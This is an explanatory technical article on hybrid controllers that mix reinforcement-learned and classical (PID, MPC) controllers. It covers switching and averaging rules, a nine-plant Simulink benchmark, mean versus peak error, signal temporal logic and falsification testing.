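# Hybrid controllers that combine a learned controller with a classical one: random switching, averaging and scenario-dependent switching

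## Two controllers in one control loop

A hybrid controller is a control program that contains two or more complete controllers and forms its command from theirs, either by choosing one of them at each moment or by mixing their outputs. Typically one constituent is a learned controller, most often a neural network trained by trial and error. The other is a classical controller, which an engineer designed from a model of the machine or by tuning a known formula. (Control theorists also use "hybrid system" for anything that mixes smooth motion with sudden jumps. A controller that switches happens to be one of those too, but the name refers to the mixture of controllers.)

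Classical controllers are much better established in industry than learned ones. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) surveyed its industry committee about PID control and model predictive control, the two classical methods that matter most for hybrids. Of the respondents, 91 percent rated the impact of PID control as high, and 62 percent said the same of model predictive control. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) note in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control* that research successes with learned controllers have not yet led to widespread industrial use. They tested four learning algorithms against a classical baseline, which remained competitive in accuracy and reliability on several problems. But in one case, with a saturated actuator and dynamics missing from the model, the learned controllers stayed stable and the baseline did not. Results like these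 make it attractive to use both kinds of controller together.

### A car, a radar and a command

Adaptive cruise control is a convenient example because the task is familiar and a complete model is public. The car should travel at the speed the driver has set, unless a car ahead gets too close, in which case it should keep a safe distance. The car is the plant, the physical system being controlled. Sensors measure its state, with a radar measuring the distance and relative speed of the car in front and a wheel sensor measuring the car's own speed. The controller turns these measurements into a command, u, which here is an acceleration. An actuator, the throttle or the brake, carries out the command. A disturbance is anything from outside that pushes the car off its target. The cruise-control diagram in teaching slides from the University of Illinois includes the slope of the road and the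 uncertain mass of the vehicle, and braking by a car in front is another disturbance.

MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control* puts numbers on this. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed v:

d_safe = 10 + 1.4 · v

The car starts at 20 m/s, 40 metres behind a lead car travelling at 25 m/s. Its safe distance at that speed is 38 metres, so it may accelerate toward the set speed of 30 m/s. But the safe distance grows as the car speeds up, reaching 52 metres at 30 m/s. Ten times a second, the controller must balance the set speed against the safe distance, using acceleration commands between −3 and 2 m/s². The model includes a lag, so half a second after a command changes, the actual acceleration has covered only about 63 percent of the change.

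In feedback control, each command changes the car's motion, the sensors measure the change, and the next command depends on that measurement. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a summary of a control textbook's opening chapter, lists the merits and drawbacks of feedback. A feedback controller can hold a speed uphill without a map of the hill, because it acts on the measured difference between the actual and desired speed. But badly designed feedback can make a system unstable, and feedback also carries sensor noise into the motion. In a hybrid, the choice between two controllers changes where the car goes next, and so changes the measurements from which both will compute their next commands.

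### Three ways to compute the command

A PID controller works from the error e, the difference between the desired and the measured value. Its command is the sum of a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

u(t) = k_P · e(t) + k_I · ∫ e dt + k_D · de/dt

The proportional term counteracts the present error, but on its own it leaves some error uncorrected. A steady climb takes extra throttle, and a purely proportional controller supplies it only while the car is too slow. The integral term adds up past error and keeps growing until the error is gone. The derivative term reacts to how fast the error is changing, which serves as a short-range forecast. An engineer therefore has three numbers to tune, the gains k. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID dominates the process industries because it works reasonably well in most applications, generally needs no model of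 the process, and is relatively easy to tune by established rules.

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a model of the plant. At every step the controller uses the model and the current measurements to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of future commands, then searches for the sequence with the lowest cost within limits the engineer has set. For cruise control, the cost reflects the difference between actual and set speed, and the limits are the acceleration range and the safe distance. A linear model predicts the motion of both cars over the next five seconds. The controller sends only the first command of the best sequence to the car. A tenth of a second later it discards the rest and solves the problem again with new measurements, which provide the feedback. The commands are chosen to suit the model, so they can be poor where the real car behaves differently.

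A reinforcement-learned controller of the common kind uses neither a hand-tuned formula nor an optimisation while it runs. It is a neural network, the policy, that maps measurements straight to a command. The engineering effort goes into the training, and above all into the reward, the number that the training algorithm tries to make large. MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control* shows the procedure on the same car. Three numbers enter the network: the speed error e, its integral over time and the car's own speed. At each step t the simulation returns the reward

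r_t = −(0.1 · e_t² + u_{t−1}²) + M_t

where u_{t−1} is the previous command and M_t is a bonus of 1 whenever the car is within half a metre per second of its target speed. The formula penalises a wrong speed, and it penalises hard acceleration and braking. Distance does not appear in it. Distance enters through the target speed, which drops to the lead car's speed, if that is lower, when the gap falls below the safe distance.

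DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic learns to estimate the long-run reward that follows from a given measurement and command. The actor, which is the controller, shifts its commands to raise the critic's estimate. Random noise added to the commands during training makes the car try alternatives. The MathWorks example runs 500 episodes of at most 60 seconds each, for a maximum of a little over eight hours of simulated driving. Every episode starts with the lead car between 31 and 90 metres ahead. The procedure does not guarantee a sensible command in situations that did not occur during training.

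### One formula, three rules for the weight

Feed the same measurements to a learned and a classical controller, and each returns a command. A hybrid can combine the two as

u = w · u_learned + (1 − w) · u_classical

where w, the blending weight, is the learned controller's share and lies between 0 and 1. With w = 1 the learned controller alone drives the car; with w = 0 the classical one does. The result always lies between the two constituents' commands, so it stays within the actuator's range whenever both of them do.

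*When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of hybrid that differ only in how they set w. Random switching sets w to 0 or 1 at random and holds it for a fixed time, either 0.1 seconds (the shortest step of the simulation) or 1 second. Averaging fixes w at 1/2. Scenario-dependent switching sets w to 0 or 1 based on the measured state. For example, if one controller has the smaller average error and the other recovers faster from upsets, a rule can give control to the second whenever the error exceeds a threshold and return it to the first once the plant has settled.

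Suppose the lead car brakes, and the classical controller computes −0.5 m/s² while the learned one computes −2.5 m/s². Averaging gives −1.5 m/s², which neither controller computed. Random switching gives one of the two commands. With a hold time of one second, the choice of controller stays fixed while a car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres, whatever the radar measures. Scenario-dependent switching gives the command of the controller that the designer assigned to a shrinking gap. Both controllers respond to the state of the road under all three rules, but the weight w responds to it only under scenario-dependent switching.

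Some combinations do not fit the formula. *Extreme Motion Generation via Hybrid Null-Space Control for Straight-Line Path Following* (2026) separates switching designs from additive ones. The standard additive design is residual reinforcement learning, in which a network learns a correction that the hybrid adds to a fixed classical command. The shares then no longer sum to one, and the network's output is not a complete command that could drive the plant alone. The paper's own robot controller is a switching design. It divides the robot's possible joint positions by how close they are to the mechanical limits and uses the most reliable controller in each region.

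### The benchmark and its nine plants

Song and colleagues studied hybrid controllers as the last of three questions. They mainly wanted to build a public test bed of cyber-physical systems (machines that software controls through sensors and actuators) with learned controllers in place of the original ones. Companies keep most such systems confidential, and much earlier work on learned control used small textbook problems such as balancing a pole on a cart. The *Empirical Study* part of the project's website lists about fifty candidates, from highway lane changes to an ethylene oxide plant. The team kept nine that were open, well documented, complex enough to resemble industrial practice, and available in Simulink, MathWorks' graphical modelling environment. The nine systems cover seven domains, and three are for driver assistance. The number of Simulink blocks roughly indicates each model's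 complexity.

| Plant | Task | Built-in controller | Blocks | Constituents of the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | MPC | 297 | MPC and DDPG |
| Lane keeping | Keep the car in the centre of its lane | MPC | 427 | none built |
| Automatic parking | Park on a target spot | MPC | 224 | none built |
| Chemical reactor | Move the reaction to a new conversion rate | MPC | 316 | MPC and TD3 |
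| Rocket landing | Land on a target position | MPC | 175 | none built |
| Fuel control | Hold the air-to-fuel ratio of an engine | PI and feedforward | 281 | PI and feedforward, and DDPG |
| Wind turbine | Hold demanded values for key components | PID and lookup table | 161 | none built |
| Steam condenser | Hold a reference pressure | PID | 56 | none built |
| Water tank | Hold a reference water level | PID | 919 | DDPG and TD3 |

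PI is PID without the derivative term. The feedforward part of the fuel controller estimates the air flowing into the cylinder from a measurement at the inlet, so it can adjust the fuel before an error appears in the exhaust. TD3 is a successor to DDPG that trains two critics to reduce the overestimates a single critic tends to produce.

For each plant, the team tried several learning algorithms, network configurations and reward functions and selected the best results. Their cruise-control reward addresses distance more directly than the one in the MathWorks example, penalising any violation of the safe distance and otherwise rewarding closeness to the set speed. The original wind turbine design uses two controllers of different types, and the learned controller replaced only the one that sets the generator's torque.

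The team then built hybrids for four of the nine: cruise control, fuel control, the water tank and the chemical reactor. They picked these because the available controllers had shown different strengths, both in ordinary runs and under falsification, an automated search for inputs that make a system violate its specification. This was sensible for a first exploration, but because a combination already looked promising on these plants, the results can't be used to estimate how often a hybrid would help on a plant chosen without that knowledge.

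The water tank also differs from the other plants because its hybrid combines two learned controllers, one trained with DDPG and one with TD3. The team left out the tank's PID controller because it oscillated and performed so poorly, so a second network replaces u_classical in the formula. The tank results are therefore evidence about switching and averaging, but not about the merits of pairing learned with classical control. The evidence on that question comes from the benchmark's other three plants.

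### Older relatives and the redundancy argument

Engineers used several controllers on one plant long before neural networks were an option. An aircraft responds to its control surfaces very differently at different speeds and altitudes, and in the early 1950s autopilot designers began to handle this with gain scheduling. They designed a family of linear controllers, one for each operating condition, and selected among them using a measured variable such as altitude or Mach number. *Research on gain scheduling* (2000) surveys the method and lists car-engine control among its early applications. Scenario-dependent switching works in much the same way, but with a neural network among the candidates. Gain scheduling appealed to designers partly because they could apply well-established linear methods to each controller, which they cannot do with the network.

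Multiple-model control is used for plants whose properties are uncertain or change over time. The controller holds a set of models that together cover the possibilities, compares each model's predictions with the plant's measured behaviour, and bases its command on the closest match or on a weighted blend of several. Switching and blending therefore both have classical precedents. This method of choosing is harder to apply in a hybrid, because a policy trained with DDPG or TD3 comes without a model whose predictions can be checked against the plant. The designer therefore needs some other basis for setting w.

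Recent designs mix these traditions. In one of the two hybrids in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026), the learned policy schedules the gains of a classical controller, which still computes the command. The network outputs twelve factors, each between about one half and two, that multiply those gains. In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026), the supervisor that switches between the learned policy and a fallback is also trained.

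Song and colleagues instead justify their hybrids by redundancy, citing two road-vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448, in support of doubling or tripling a module to make a system more reliable. Their hybrids fit that pattern in one respect, since a neural network and a PID formula are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Otherwise the analogy is rather weak. A disagreement between two controllers shows that something is wrong, but identifying the faulty one by vote takes a third. Random switching and averaging also include no fault detection. If the learned controller commands full throttle toward a braking car, averaging still applies half of that command, and random switching applies all of it about half the time.

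To protect against the failure of one of its controllers, a hybrid needs a rule for recognising the failure. The Simplex architecture has such a rule, and a simple verified controller takes over from a complex unverified one. Without one, a hybrid can still do better than either controller alone, but only if the two err in different ways. Their errors can then partly cancel, or each controller can handle the situations in which it errs less.

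## Average error, peak error and why two controllers may complement each other

Whether two controllers err in different ways depends partly on how one measures error, and two common measures often rank the same controllers differently. Mean error (MAE) is the average distance from the target over a run. Peak error (MAXERR) is the largest distance at any moment of the run. For a run of N samples with error e_k at sample k,

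mean error = (|e_1| + |e_2| + … + |e_N|) / N

peak error = the largest of |e_1|, |e_2|, …, |e_N|

A controller that is always slightly off has a larger mean error but a smaller peak error than one that is almost perfect except for one sudden, large error.

### How the benchmark computes the two measures

Song and colleagues simulated each plant with 100 randomly generated input signals, such as different accelerations of the lead car, and averaged both measures over the 100 runs. Their MAXERR is therefore an average of 100 peaks and can hide a single very bad run. If 99 runs peak at 0.2 and one peaks at 1.0, MAXERR is only 0.208. Such a run does show up in a separate measure of how often the plant stays within a hard limit. Three more measures cover how much of the time the plant is in a steady state, how reliably it recovers from upsets, and whether it moves at all, since a parked car would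 also avoid getting too close to other cars.

Error is also defined differently for each plant. In cruise control, only driving faster than the set speed counts, so a car that is too slow has an error of zero. In the reactor, only deviations between seconds 25 and 30 count, and in the water tank, only those in three one-second windows, so a spike outside these periods affects neither the average nor the peak error.

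Fixed windows have an advantage if every run lasts to the end of the window. *Praxist* (2026) compared controllers on a plant that is unstable without feedback, where runs end when control is lost. The better controllers lasted longer, so their runs included more of the large errors that come just before failure. Measured by an error percentile over full runs, two feedback controllers were only 10 and 5 percent better than no feedback. Over the period before any run ended, feedback cut the error by about 40 percent.

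### Single controllers on nine plants

Neither kind of controller was better throughout. The table shows which kind did well on each measure, by the account of Song and colleagues.

| Plant | Good mean error | Good peak error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | both | both |
| Lane keeping | both | both |
| Automatic parking | learned | classical |
| Chemical reactor | classical | learned |
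| Rocket landing | both | classical |
| Fuel control | classical | learned |
| Wind turbine | learned | classical |
| Steam condenser | learned | learned |
| Water tank | learned | learned |

The reactor is the clearest case for a hybrid because its classical controller had a low mean error but a high peak error, while its learned controller had the reverse. Fuel control showed the same split. In parking and on the wind turbine, the learned controllers had the better mean error and the classical ones the better peak error, but these two cases are weaker. According to the project's results page, *rq1 performance*, the TD3 parking controller came close to the classical one on both measures. On the turbine, both learned controllers broke the hard limit too often to be considered reliable, according to the same page.

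Song and colleagues rescaled every measure to a score between 0 and 1, with higher values better. When they write that the reactor's TD3 controller has a "high MAXERR but low MAE", they mean that its peak error is small and its mean error is large. Scores of this kind don't show the size of the original errors, so a wide gap on the chart may correspond to a small difference in the plant.

Mean and peak error gave less reason to combine controllers in the other two plants that later received hybrids. In cruise control, the classical controller had a smaller mean error than the learned ones and matched them on the hard limit, steady state, recovery and movement. The reason for a hybrid there came from falsification, in which the DDPG controller performed better. In the water tank, DDPG had the smaller mean error of the two learned controllers, and TD3 had the better steady state.

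Standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee small peak errors, because it maximises a sum of rewards and a policy can make up for one large error with many small improvements elsewhere. To limit peaks, *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second critic that estimates the largest future cost instead of a long-run sum.

The fuel controller's small peaks may come from its reward, which turned negative once the deviation passed a threshold. Song and colleagues did not test this by training the same network without the threshold, but other work shows that the choice of reward affects performance. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026) trained policies that adjust the settings of a PID or MPC controller, and compared four rewards under simulated cyberattacks. A reward for reducing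 both present and accumulated error gave the best resilience, with low tracking error. Policies trained with a plain linear penalty on the error learned faster but were less robust.

### A worked example with 100 samples

Suppose controller A has an error of 0.1 at 99 of 100 samples and 3.0 at the other. Its mean error is (99 × 0.1 + 3.0) / 100 = 0.129, and its peak error is 3.0. Controller B has an error of 0.3 at every sample, so its mean and peak are both 0.3. The numbers are hypothetical, but A's pattern of errors matches that of the reactor's classical controller, and B's matches that of the learned one. The plant must stay within 0.5 of its target.

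| Rule | Mean error | Peak error | Within 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.129 | 3.0 | no |
| B alone | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |
| Perfect selector | 0.102 | 0.3 | yes |
| Selector one sample late | 0.131 | 3.0 | no |
| Coin toss at each sample | 0.2145 (expected) | 3.0 or 0.3 | half the time |
| Average, errors of the same sign | 0.2145 | 1.65 | no |
| Average, errors of opposite sign | 0.1125 | 1.35 | no |

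The perfect selector uses A everywhere except at the spike, where it uses B. Its mean and peak errors are both lower than A's, and it matches B's peak error with about a third of B's mean error. It is the only hybrid certain to stay within the limit. B alone also stays within it, so an engineer who cares only about the limit does not need a hybrid here.

A fair coin toss gives an expected mean error halfway between those of A and B, and it selects A at the spike half the time. Averaging gives the same mean error if the two errors have the same sign, because nothing cancels. It reduces a spike of 3.0 to 1.65, which is still more than three times the limit. If the signs are opposite, the errors partly cancel and the mean error falls to 0.1125, lower than either controller's, but the spike is still 1.35.

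The late selector switches to B only after the spike, so it incurs A's full error of 3.0 and then uses B for a sample at which A would have been better. Its mean error is therefore slightly higher than A's. False alarms matter much less, since each unnecessary switch to B adds 0.002 to the mean error. A selector that catches the spike can make 13 such switches before its mean error exceeds A's.

Many comparisons report a third measure, the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight by squaring all errors before averaging. It is 0.316 for A and 0.300 for B, so B is slightly better by this measure, although its mean error is more than twice A's.

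### Why errors from separate runs do not splice

The example is seriously flawed because it combines errors from two separate runs, one controlled entirely by A and the other entirely by B. If B had been in control before the spike, feedback would have put the plant in a different state, and A's spike might have been smaller, larger or absent. When B takes over from A, it starts from a state it might never have reached by itself, and B's own run doesn't show what its error would be there.

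A real plant can behave very differently from this arithmetic, as the cruise-control car shows. Suppose the errors are speeds in metres per second above a fixed target. At its maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car needs almost a second and a half, or about 15 control steps, to go from an error of 0.1 to one of 3.0, so the spike cannot be a single sample. This helps a selector, because the growing error is some warning of the peak. But if B takes over at the peak, it starts with an error of 3.0 rather than 0.3, and needs at least a second of full braking to remove it. Averaging has a similar problem, because the average of two commands puts the car on a third path, where the errors need not equal the average of the two controllers' separate errors.

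Experiments with single networks show that a network's error on recorded states is a poor predictor of its error when it controls the robot. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) trained networks to imitate an expert at a simulated pick-and-place task, with a separate network for each stiffness and damping setting of the robot's joint controller. The network for a stiff, lightly damped setting had the smallest error on the expert's recorded states, but the largest peak error and the highest failure rate when it controlled the robot. The network for a soft, heavily damped setting had a larger error on the recorded states but never failed at the task.

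*From Privileged Control to Deployable Adaptation* (2026) similarly found that giving a network a history of measurements improved its fit to recorded commands, but that the networks with and without the history both failed every closed-loop trial. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026), a network trained only offline pushed the simulated plant into states outside the network's training data.

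None of these experiments involved a hybrid, but they are directly relevant to the worked example because a controller that takes over mid-run has the same difficulty as a network trained on someone else's recordings.

### Evidence that two controllers complement each other

Splicing is unnecessary if one controller drives each run throughout. An engineer can give both controllers the same 100 inputs and compare the results on each. Suppose each controller breaks the limit on ten inputs. If they fail on the same ten, choosing between them cannot prevent any failures. If the two sets do not overlap, choosing the right controller for each input prevents them all. If the failures are independent, the controllers will both fail on about one input in 100.

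The benchmark's results are averages over the 100 runs, so they do not show whether the reactor's classical controller had its worst peaks on inputs that the learned controller handled easily or on inputs that were hard for both.

A hybrid can exploit differences in how its controllers fail only if it can predict which one is about to do badly. It needs a measurement that indicates this before the error grows, such as the gap to the car ahead or the size of a change in the target. The indication must also come early enough for the other controller to act, which in the car means a second or more.

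The takeover also needs a test, which is straightforward to run in simulation by saving the plant's state shortly before each of A's error spikes, restarting from there with B in control, and measuring the error. If B keeps the error small, the selector's result in the worked example is at least attainable. If B does no better than A from those states, the two controllers only appeared complementary because they were compared on different trajectories.

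### Other comparisons of learned and classical controllers

Most comparisons of reinforcement learning with model-based control cover a single application, as *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) points out, so there is no general rule about which kind of controller has the smaller mean error and which the smaller peak error. The tests by Agyei and colleagues are more helpful than most because they cover several plants. Their classical baseline was linear quadratic integral control (LQI), which uses a linear model to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort, and includes an integral term. In the table, which compares LQI with TD3, accumulated error gives late errors more weight, and overshoot is how far the plant swings past a new target.

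| Plant | Accumulated error, LQI | Accumulated error, TD3 | Overshoot, LQI | Overshoot, TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactor | 5.60 | 1.30 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two masses joined by a spring | 10.07 | 18.24 | 11.2% | 0.3% |
| Underwater vehicle | 31.2 | 3.3 | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Quadrotor, simulated | 37.11 | 33.93 | 17.0% | 37.5% |
| Quadrotor, real | 53.4 | 50.1 | 30.0% | 21.7% |

Overshoot serves a similar purpose to peak error, but the two differ because right after a step in the target the largest deviation is the step itself. Only the masses and spring reproduce the split that Song and colleagues found in their reactor. The underwater vehicle and the simulated quadrotor show the reverse. On the real quadrotor, TD3 did better than LQI on both measures, and LQI had the largest overshoot of the five controllers tested. LQI had by far the smaller overshoot in simulation, so a switching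 rule designed from the simulated results would have relied on it to limit overshoot.

These figures probably overstate how well the learned controllers perform relative to the classical ones. Agyei and colleagues used the same LQI weights on every plant, to avoid favouring the baseline, but reported the best of five training runs for each learning algorithm. The benchmark has a similar imbalance, since its learned controllers were the best of several variants and its classical ones were used as documented. The PID controllers that overshot in the condenser and the water tank may have been poorly tuned, in which case retuning them could have been simpler than adding a network.

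In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) compared learned and classical controllers on quadrotors, including one with a fixed arm. They argue that earlier studies often gave the learned controller a clearly defined objective, training data from the actual task and information about the upcoming path, while the classical controller lacked some of these. When both controllers had all three, the gap was much smaller than earlier papers had reported.

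The two controllers still differed in a way that a hybrid could use. The classical controller eventually brought the tracking error to zero but was slower to recover from a large initial disturbance. The learned controller recovered quickly but kept a small offset. In a ball-catching test with the arm, the learned controller caught 65 percent of balls when it had 0.79 seconds to reach them, compared with 30 percent for the classical one. With 1.99 seconds, the rates were 99 and 97 percent.

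The learned controller therefore tends to have the lower error over short runs, and the classical controller over long ones. But any controller has access to the size of the current error, so a selector could use it to tell early which of the two is likely to do better. Kunapuli and colleagues did not build such a hybrid, and whether the classical controller would take over smoothly from the learned one is untested.

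Two other comparisons suggest that a controller's strengths don't depend only on whether it is learned or classical. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) compares five learned and six classical controllers on the same simulated underwater vehicle as it follows a pipeline. The best performers included PPO and TRPO, two learning methods that limit how much the policy changes in each update, and a classical method that uses a model to cancel the vehicle's nonlinear behaviour. DDPG and TD3, the algorithms in the benchmark's hybrids, each failed in a specific way. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, the controller that resembled B was a classical adaptive one, which never diverged but had a persistent tracking offset.

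An offset of this kind can often be removed without a second controller. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) compared controllers that hold a plasma at the right height in a simulated fusion device. The target rose by 50 mm, stayed there and came back within a quarter of a second. PID had less than half the accumulated error of the learned controller, 6.67 against 14.14 (in units of 10⁻⁵ m·s²), but the learned controller had a slightly smaller peak error, 36.8 mm against 37.9 mm. This was the same split as in the reactor, and it seemed to support using a hybrid.

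The learned controller had received only the current height, so it lacked PID's integral term. Adding one reduced its accumulated error to 3.06 and left its peak error at 36.8 mm, which made it better than PID on both measures. The networks trained by Agyei and colleagues received the integral of the error from the start, and all reached their targets without a lasting offset in the standard tests.

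## How a hybrid controller is tested

Mean and peak error describe a controller's performance only on the simulated inputs, and random inputs may all be easy. In the benchmark's 100 random runs per plant, at least one controller for every plant never broke the hard limit, so those runs are of little use for judging which controller is safest. Song and colleagues therefore added falsification, an automated search for violations. It needs a requirement that a computer can check and a number that measures how close each run came to violating it.

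### Five requirements in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals that change over time. Its basic statements compare a signal with a number, such as "the speed is at most 30 m/s". Connectives (and, or, not, if–then) combine these statements, and temporal operators specify when they hold within a time interval. "Always" (□) means that a statement holds at every moment of the interval, and "eventually" (◇) means that it holds at one or more moments. Both can be defined using a third operator, "until".

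The benchmark uses five types of requirement. In the cruise-control versions below, a run lasts 50 seconds, d is the gap to the car ahead, v is the car's own speed, and the arrow means "if–then".

| Type | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | The gap is never shorter than the safe distance | □[0,50] (d ≥ d_safe) |
| Soft safety | The car never exceeds its set speed | □[0,50] (v ≤ v_set) |
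| Steady state | At some point a 40-second stretch begins in which the gap stays at least 0.2 m above the safe distance | ◇[0,50] □[0,40] (d ≥ d_safe + 0.2) |
| Resilience | Whenever the gap falls below that level, it recovers within a second | □[0,50] (d < d_safe + 0.2 → ◇[0,1] (d ≥ d_safe + 0.2)) |
| Liveness | At some point the car moves at 1 m/s or more | ◇[0,50] (v ≥ 1) |

Hard and soft safety have the same form, but any violation of hard safety counts as a failure. The team used soft safety to measure deviations, from which it computed mean and peak error.

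The formulas can be stricter or weaker than their names suggest. The steady-state requirement calls for a 40-second stretch, which must begin in the first ten seconds of a 50-second run, so a car that comes too close for a moment at second 20 fails it however well it drives otherwise. Resilience can fail even when hard safety holds, for example if the car spends several seconds 0.1 m above the safe distance. Liveness is very weak, since a car already moving at the start meets it immediately.

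### Computing a robustness value

STL also has a numerical measure, the robustness value, because a yes-or-no result gives a search no guidance when nearly every input it tries satisfies the requirement. For the statement v ≤ 30, the value at any moment is 30 − v. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over its interval and "eventually" takes the maximum. A run satisfies the requirement if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

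Here is a hypothetical five-sample run in which the car ahead brakes. The safe distance is 10 + 1.4 · v, as before.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Safe distance (m) | Gap (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 17.5 | 34.5 | 37.5 | 3.0 |

The robustness value for hard safety is the smallest margin, 0.1, so the car always stays at least 10 centimetres beyond the required distance. If the car ahead brakes slightly harder and the gap at second 2 is 42.0 m, the value becomes −0.2 and the run violates hard safety.

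The resilience requirement allows the gap to be too short if it recovers within a second, so every one-second window must contain a moment with enough distance. Subtracting the extra 0.2 m from the original margins gives 4.8, 1.8, −0.1, 0.4 and 2.8, so the gap is too short only at second 2. The largest values in the windows that start at each sample are 4.8, 1.8, 0.4, 2.8 and 2.8 (the last window has only one sample). The smallest of these is 0.4, which is positive, so the run satisfies the requirement.

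For an "always" requirement, the value depends only on the worst moment, as peak error does. A car that comes 20 centimetres too close for an instant gets the same −0.2 as one that stays that close for half a minute.

Another weakness appears when a requirement combines different physical quantities. In this run the car has 0.1 metres to spare on distance and, with a set speed of 30 m/s, 5 m/s to spare on speed. "And" takes the smaller number, although metres and metres per second are not comparable. The signal with the smaller numbers may then guide the whole search. A tool called ForeSee deals with this by computing numbers for some parts of the formula and treating the others as true or false.

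### The search, step by step

An input such as the lead car's acceleration is a continuous curve, which an algorithm cannot adjust at infinitely many points. Falsification tools therefore describe the curve by its values at a few control points and fill in the rest. After that, the procedure is a loop:

1. Propose an input.
2. Simulate the plant with its controller on that input.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
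4. If the value is negative, stop and report the input as a counterexample.
5. Otherwise use the values found so far to propose another input, until the budget of simulations runs out.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the loop with a car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over a 50-second run and three describe the brake, so the search has ten dimensions. Full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2 and a value of about −0.2, which ends the search.

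Search algorithms differ mainly in the fifth step. Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current input and keeps the change if robustness falls. If robustness rises by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that decreases during the search. With Δ = 0.1, it keeps the change 37 percent of the time at T = 0.1 and less than 1 percent of the time at T = 0.02. Accepting such changes early in the search helps the algorithm leave a local minimum, an input that has lower robustness than all its neighbours but does not cause a violation.

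Song and colleagues used simulated annealing and three other algorithms. Global Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of trial inputs toward lower robustness and restarts from new places. CMA-ES draws inputs from a probability distribution and shifts it toward the ones with the lowest robustness. SOAR (stochastic optimization with adaptive restart) estimates robustness at inputs it has not yet simulated, then simulates those where a low value seems likely. Global Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES are part of a tool called Breach, while SOAR and simulated annealing are part of another, S-TaLiRo.

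All four algorithms involve chance, so the team ran each one 30 times on each controller, with at most 300 simulations per trial. A controller that passes all 120 trials has therefore gone through 36,000 simulations. The trials tested only hard safety, so the benchmark's results on steady state and resilience come from the random runs, which don't search for the worst case.

### How often the single controllers failed

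The table shows how many of each algorithm's 30 trials found a violation. It covers the eight controllers that the team later combined into hybrids.

| Controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Annealing | SOAR | Total of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, MPC | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 21 |
| Cruise control, DDPG | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fuel control, PI and feedforward | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
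| Chemical reactor, MPC | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 118 |
| Chemical reactor, TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tank, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Water tank, TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In all three plants that pair a classical controller with a learned one, it was harder to find inputs that made the learned controller fail. The difference was largest for the reactor, where the classical controller also had the higher peak error. On random inputs, the reactor's classical controller did well on the hard limit, a deviation of at most 0.5, but a directed search needed only 36 to 57 simulations on average to find an input that made it exceed that limit.

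The same searches broke a TD3 cruise controller in 41 of 120 trials, about twice as often as the classical one, and two other learned fuel controllers in 40 and 34 trials. The table therefore does not show that learned controllers are safer in general. Its DDPG controllers were the hardest to break of three candidates on each of these two plants. Choosing the best of several candidates by a noisy test tends to underestimate the winner's failure rate, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than 2 and 0 in 120. This bias could also affect the hybrids' results, because the team tested them with the same four searches that had helped to select their component controllers.

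The totals also don't estimate how often a plant would fail in use. In each trial, an algorithm searches for bad inputs by trying up to 300, and the trial succeeds if it finds one. The reactor's total of 118 therefore means that bad inputs exist and are easy to find, but they could still be rare in operation.

### What zero failures can mean

A single counterexample proves that the requirement does not hold for all inputs, at least for the simulated plant. If the search finds no counterexample, either none exists or the algorithm missed it.

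Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES never broke the classical fuel controller in 60 trials, but simulated annealing broke it in 9 of 30 and SOAR in 11 of 30. A team that used only Breach, with Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, would have recorded no failures for this controller. The learned fuel controller trained with PPO failed in all 30 trials under Nelder–Mead but in none under simulated annealing or SOAR. No algorithm in the benchmark found every kind of failure.

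Running more trials with one algorithm helps only a little. If an algorithm had a 10 percent chance of finding a bad input in each trial, it would find none in 30 trials about 4 percent of the time. Finding none in 30 trials is therefore compatible with a success rate of nearly 10 percent. If the algorithm tends to get stuck before it reaches the bad inputs, its chance of finding one may be close to zero, however bad they are.

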